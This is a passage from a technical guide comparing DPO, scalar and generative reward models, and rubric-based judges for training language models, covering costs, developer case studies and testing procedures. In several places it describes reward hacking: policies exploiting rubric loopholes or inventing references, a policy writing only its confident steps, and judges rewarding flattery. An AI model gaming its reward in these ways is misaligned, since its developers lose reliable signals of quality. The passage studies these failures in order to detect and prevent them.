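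Here *r̂* is the reward model's score, rescaled so that the answers to each prompt have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A summary within the limit gets 1.73 if its score is one standard deviation above the mean and 1.27 if it is one below. A summary over the limit gets 0, whatever its score.

### Labels, audits and the strength of optimisation

Explicit reward models did better than implicit ones with small datasets in Shi and colleagues' experiments, so having few labels is not in itself a reason to prefer DPO. But Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A developer with so few should probably use an existing scorer and keep the labels for testing it.

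The need to audit the training objective is a stronger reason to use a reward model. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*, a newsletter post from early 2024, points out that a reward model usually needs no specially worded prompt, which makes it simple to test. With DPO, developers can't audit the scores until the policy exists, so an audit can't stop a bad objective before training begins.

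A developer who plans to optimise heavily should also plan to buy new labels, because the reward model's own score won't show over-optimisation. If the budget can't cover them, light optimisation is safer with either method, such as a short DPO run with a large β or best-of-n sampling with a small n.

### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI used DPO to train its open models. Imitating good answers no longer improved the model, so the developers paired each good answer with a worse one, on the theory that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer. They wanted to improve the model's reasoning rather than fit human tastes more closely. DPO suits this approach because it only needs to know which answer in each pair is better.

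NVIDIA chose an explicit scalar reward model for Nemotron-Cascade. It fitted a 72-billion-parameter network to 82,000 preference pairs, some from public human-labelled datasets and some that it generated. NVIDIA reports that it used a network so much larger than the policies because smaller reward models scored answers more on style than on overall quality, and larger ones handled unfamiliar answers better. Prompts unlike those in the preference data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so NVIDIA took its training prompts from that data.

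After this stage, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on Arena-Hard rose from 71.7 to 89.9, but its score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell from 66.3 to 45.5. NVIDIA thinks one cause is that the reward model gave higher scores for qualities that can conflict with strict instructions. The combined reward described above was part of the fix.

For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA switched to a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning about the answers before scoring them. NVIDIA's stated reason is that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. It trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as the reward model, and used the same preference data and the same kind of reward model for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026).

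That reason may not apply to small judges. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar reward models were better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Generative models improved substantially up to 32 billion, while scalar models gained little even at 70 billion. The error rate of NVIDIA's scalar models on RewardBench, however, fell from 8.0% at 7 billion parameters to 4.9% at 72 billion.

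DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Programs check the easy cases. For the rest, the policy itself judges answers using rubrics (written lists of criteria), and DeepSeek trains it to judge and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek says this method scores answers robustly with only a small, diverse set of human labels, whereas scalar reward models need extensive human annotation. DeepSeek changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them produced the benefit.

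*GLM-4.5* (Z.ai, 2025) combines fixed rules, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques, and describes the robustness of this combination as crucial to training.

None of these developers reports comparing DPO with a reward model using equal data and computation. Their choices are evidence that each method can work at scale, but not that it was the best available.

### Do rubrics and model judges keep the benefits?

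A rubric is easier to reuse across policies than a trained reward model because it is plain text, which a judge can apply to any policy's answers, whatever network the policy started from. But many rubrics apply to only one prompt, so new prompts would need new criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an experiment on 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each, or about 3,000 in total.

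A language model can write the rubric, but then someone has to check that its criteria match what people want. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) addresses this by training the rubric-writing model on human comparisons of reports. The model is rewarded when its rubric ranks the preferred report above the other. This training requires preference labels, which rubrics might have avoided.

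Rubrics are also easier to inspect. A reader can see what an answer should contain and which criteria it failed, but not how reliably the judge applies them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that medium-sized language models often struggle with complex rubrics, so it trains the judge to match the median rating from several stronger models. That makes the judge another learned scorer that needs an audit. If the judge is also the policy, as at DeepSeek, it changes throughout training, and an audit of one version may not hold for the next.

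Inspecting a reward model can also reveal what labellers preferred without noticing it, such as flattery, whereas a rubric written by experts shows only what those experts intended.

*CARE* (2026) separates two kinds of rubric error: criteria with loopholes, and gaps where no criterion covers a new form of cheating. Suppose a medical rubric gives one point each for stating a dose, listing side effects and advising a visit to a doctor. An answer with the wrong dose can score three out of three, while a correct answer that leaves out the advice to see a doctor scores two. If the policy starts adding invented references, the rubric won't penalise them because no criterion mentions references. *CARE* proposes updating the rubrics during training, much as developers refit a reward model to new labels.

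Even small design choices can create loopholes. In one experiment in *FAPO* (2025), a judge rewarded the share of reasoning steps that were correct before the first error. The policy learned to write only the steps it was very confident about, and progress stalled. Researchers also patch rubric scores, as they do reward models. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of reward hacking with rubrics, reduced the reward for any answer longer than 4,096 tokens.

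The choice of rubric affects the policy, as does the choice of reward model. *Rubricon* (2026) compared two sets of rubrics for health questions, with the same 9-billion-parameter model, the same 1,204 training prompts and the same training recipe. One set produced better held-out scores at every checkpoint. However, the same judge model marked the answers in training and evaluation, so a policy could have raised its scores in both by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

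Whether to train a judge or use one off the shelf depends partly on when the developer stops training the policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared the two, using judges and policies with 4 billion parameters. When the judges gave only a verdict, the trained judge's policy peaked at a rating of 961, and the off-the-shelf judge's policy peaked at 476. When the judges reasoned first, the trained judge's policy peaked at 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the off-the-shelf judge's policy was at 542. A separate experiment showed that the judge with the highest accuracy on a fixed test need not produce the best policy, which is also true of scalar reward models.

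### What each method costs

| | Networks in memory while the policy trains | Answers to generate | Labels | Extra tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DPO** | Policy and reference policy | None | Preference pairs | β, learning rate, stopping point |
| **PPO with a scalar reward model** | Policy, reference policy, reward model and value network | Fresh answers at every step | The same pairs, plus new ones if optimisation is hard | The reward model, the KL penalty and PPO's settings |
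| **GRPO with a scalar reward model** | Policy and reward model, plus a reference policy if there is a KL penalty | Several per prompt at every step | As for PPO | The reward model and the number of answers per prompt |
| **Rubrics with a judge** | Policy and judge, unless an outside service runs the judge | Several per prompt, plus the judge's output | Criteria, and often pairs to train or test the judge | Criteria, judge's instructions, length penalties |
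| **Program checks** | Policy, plus a reference policy if there is a KL penalty | Several per prompt | Known answers or tests | Building and repairing the checks |

PPO uses a value network to predict the score of an unfinished answer. GRPO has no value network, and *WildTrace* (2026) attributes GRPO's greater efficiency to this. DPO can save memory too. Lambert explains that a developer can halve peak memory by computing the reference policy's probabilities once, before training, and storing them.

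NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter policy and 72-billion-parameter reward model total 80 billion parameters. DPO on the same policy would need 16 billion, or 8 billion if the reference model's probabilities were computed beforehand and stored. The difference in memory is proportionally smaller, because a network in training needs more memory per parameter than a frozen one.

Generating answers is often the larger expense. NVIDIA's reward-model stage ran for about 800 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, so the policy generated about 820,000 answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites older figures from Ouyang and colleagues, in which supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second) and PPO took 60, about twelve times as much. These figures leave out the cost of the labels. DPO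 should be closer to the figure for supervised fine-tuning because it generates no answers.

Judges that write out their reasoning also add compute. For Nemotron 3 Nano, each prompt had 16 answers, and comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgements. NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16. With 128 prompts per step, this cut the judgements per step from 15,360 to 2,048. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, NVIDIA went back to comparing all pairs to get a better training signal.

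Training a dedicated judge can also make long rubrics practical to use. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes training one because scoring a single research report against a full rubric with a large model would take dozens of calls.

Rubrics can be cheap at small scale. *Autorubric* trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 50 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt. The judge cost about $12 for 12,800 answers, or a tenth of a cent each, not counting the experts' work on the criteria. The average score on the validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but this probably overstates the gain because the researchers also used those prompts to choose the best checkpoint.

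### How reuse spreads the cost

Suppose that fitting and testing a reward model takes 300 GPU-hours, a DPO run takes 50, and a reinforcement-learning run takes 350. If *m* policies share the reward model, the average cost of each is

$$\frac{300}{m}+350$$

This comes to 650 GPU-hours for one policy and 400 per policy for six. It never drops below 350, because each policy still has to generate its own answers. Sharing the reward model therefore removes at most half of the 600 extra hours, and the rest are worth spending only if they produce better policies.

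How the developer uses the reward model can matter more than how often they use it. If each policy instead generates one batch of answers, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the best and worst, a run might take 100 GPU-hours. Six policies would then take an average of 150 GPU-hours each.

The calculation assumes that one reward model suits all six policies. Malik and colleagues found that reward models often trained a policy poorly when the two started from different networks. A developer who has to refit the reward model for each policy spends the 300 hours each time and can reuse only the labels, code and tests. NVIDIA's projects fit this pattern, since it used the preference dataset HelpSteer3 in training the scalar reward model for Nemotron-Cascade and then the generative judges for the two later models. Reusing labels is not an advantage of reward models over DPO, though,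 because DPO can reuse the same pairs.

Using the reward model at several stages of the same project spreads out the effort of training it without changing policies. NVIDIA used its scalar model first to improve answers in general, then again as part of the combined reward for following instructions.

### A small team with 10,000 pairs

Suppose a team has 10,000 human-labelled pairs of customer-support answers and one 8-billion-parameter model to tune. No program can check the answers, and the team has no plans for a second model. The team should train the model with DPO on 9,000 pairs and keep 1,000 for testing. It should also save several checkpoints during the first pass through the data, since DPO can over-optimise that early.

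The cheapest test that could change this decision is to fit an explicit reward model to the same 9,000 pairs and compare its held-out accuracy with that of DPO's implicit reward. This generates no answers. Suppose the explicit model gets 72% right and the implicit one 68%, and on 20% of the pairs one is right and the other wrong. The standard error of the gap is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20}{1{,}000}}\approx 0.014$$

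or 1.4 points. A gap of 4 points is unlikely to be chance, but a gap of 2 points could be.

Higher accuracy does not guarantee a better policy, so the team should next try best-of-n sampling. For each of 200 new prompts, the DPO policy writes 16 answers and the explicit reward model picks one. People compare that answer with a random one from the other 15. If the reward model's choices were no better than random, they would win about 50% of the time, with a standard error of 3.5 points. A win rate below about 57% is therefore too weak to justify more training.

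If the reward model does better than that, the team can use it to rank a batch of fresh answers and run one more round of DPO. This evidence would not justify the larger commitment of full PPO, and Ivison and colleagues found that much of a best-of-n gain can disappear in training.

Before adopting the new policy, the team should repeat the DPO run with another seed. If people prefer the first run's answers to the starting model's in 58% of comparisons, and the second run's in 53%, then chance alone can produce a 5-point difference. The team should stop when another round improves the human win rate by no more than the difference between seeds.

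If the team had 1,000 pairs instead of 10,000, it would do better to use an existing reward model or a judge with a rubric. It could then test whichever it chose on all 1,000 pairs.

### A developer that retrains several models a year

Now suppose a developer trains four models a year from a shared pool of 100,000 preference pairs, and adds new labels after each release. An explicit reward model is a reasonable choice because the developer can use it to filter data, rank answers and train policies, and can buy more labels when its scores become unreliable. The developer should still use programs to score whatever they can check. If the developer can't afford a large judge, a scalar reward model is probably better than a generative one.

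The developer should refit the reward model whenever the starting network changes, and draw training prompts from the same sources as the labelled pairs. A fixed set of test texts, such as pairs that differ only in dialect or in how much they flatter the user, would make it easy to audit each new version before any policy trains on its scores.

The best-of-n test is worth repeating on the new model's own answers before a full training run. With 500 fresh human comparisons, the win rate's standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so a win rate below about 54% would be a reason to collect more labels first.

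Another easy check is to train a second reward model with a different seed and compare the two. If they disagree on 10% of held-out pairs but on 25% of pairs written by the new policy, the policy's answers have probably moved outside the range that the labels cover. The pairs on which the reward models disagree are good ones to send to labellers. Agreement is less informative, since the two models can share mistakes.

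A DPO run on the same 100,000 pairs is the test most likely to overturn the decision. It takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning at this scale. The RL stage for Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model, took four weeks on 200 GPUs according to the online RLHF Book, which comes to about 134,000 GPU-hours. If people do not clearly prefer the reward-model policy to the DPO policy for two models in a row, the developer should go back to DPO for training. The reward model might still be worth keeping for filtering and audits.

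During each run, people should regularly compare the current policy's answers with those from an earlier checkpoint. When the newer answers stop winning, the developer should stop training, even if the reward model's score is still rising. The developer can then label some of the current answers, refit the reward model and repeat the best-of-n test. If the answers picked by the refitted model no longer beat randomly picked ones, another round of training isn't worthwhile.
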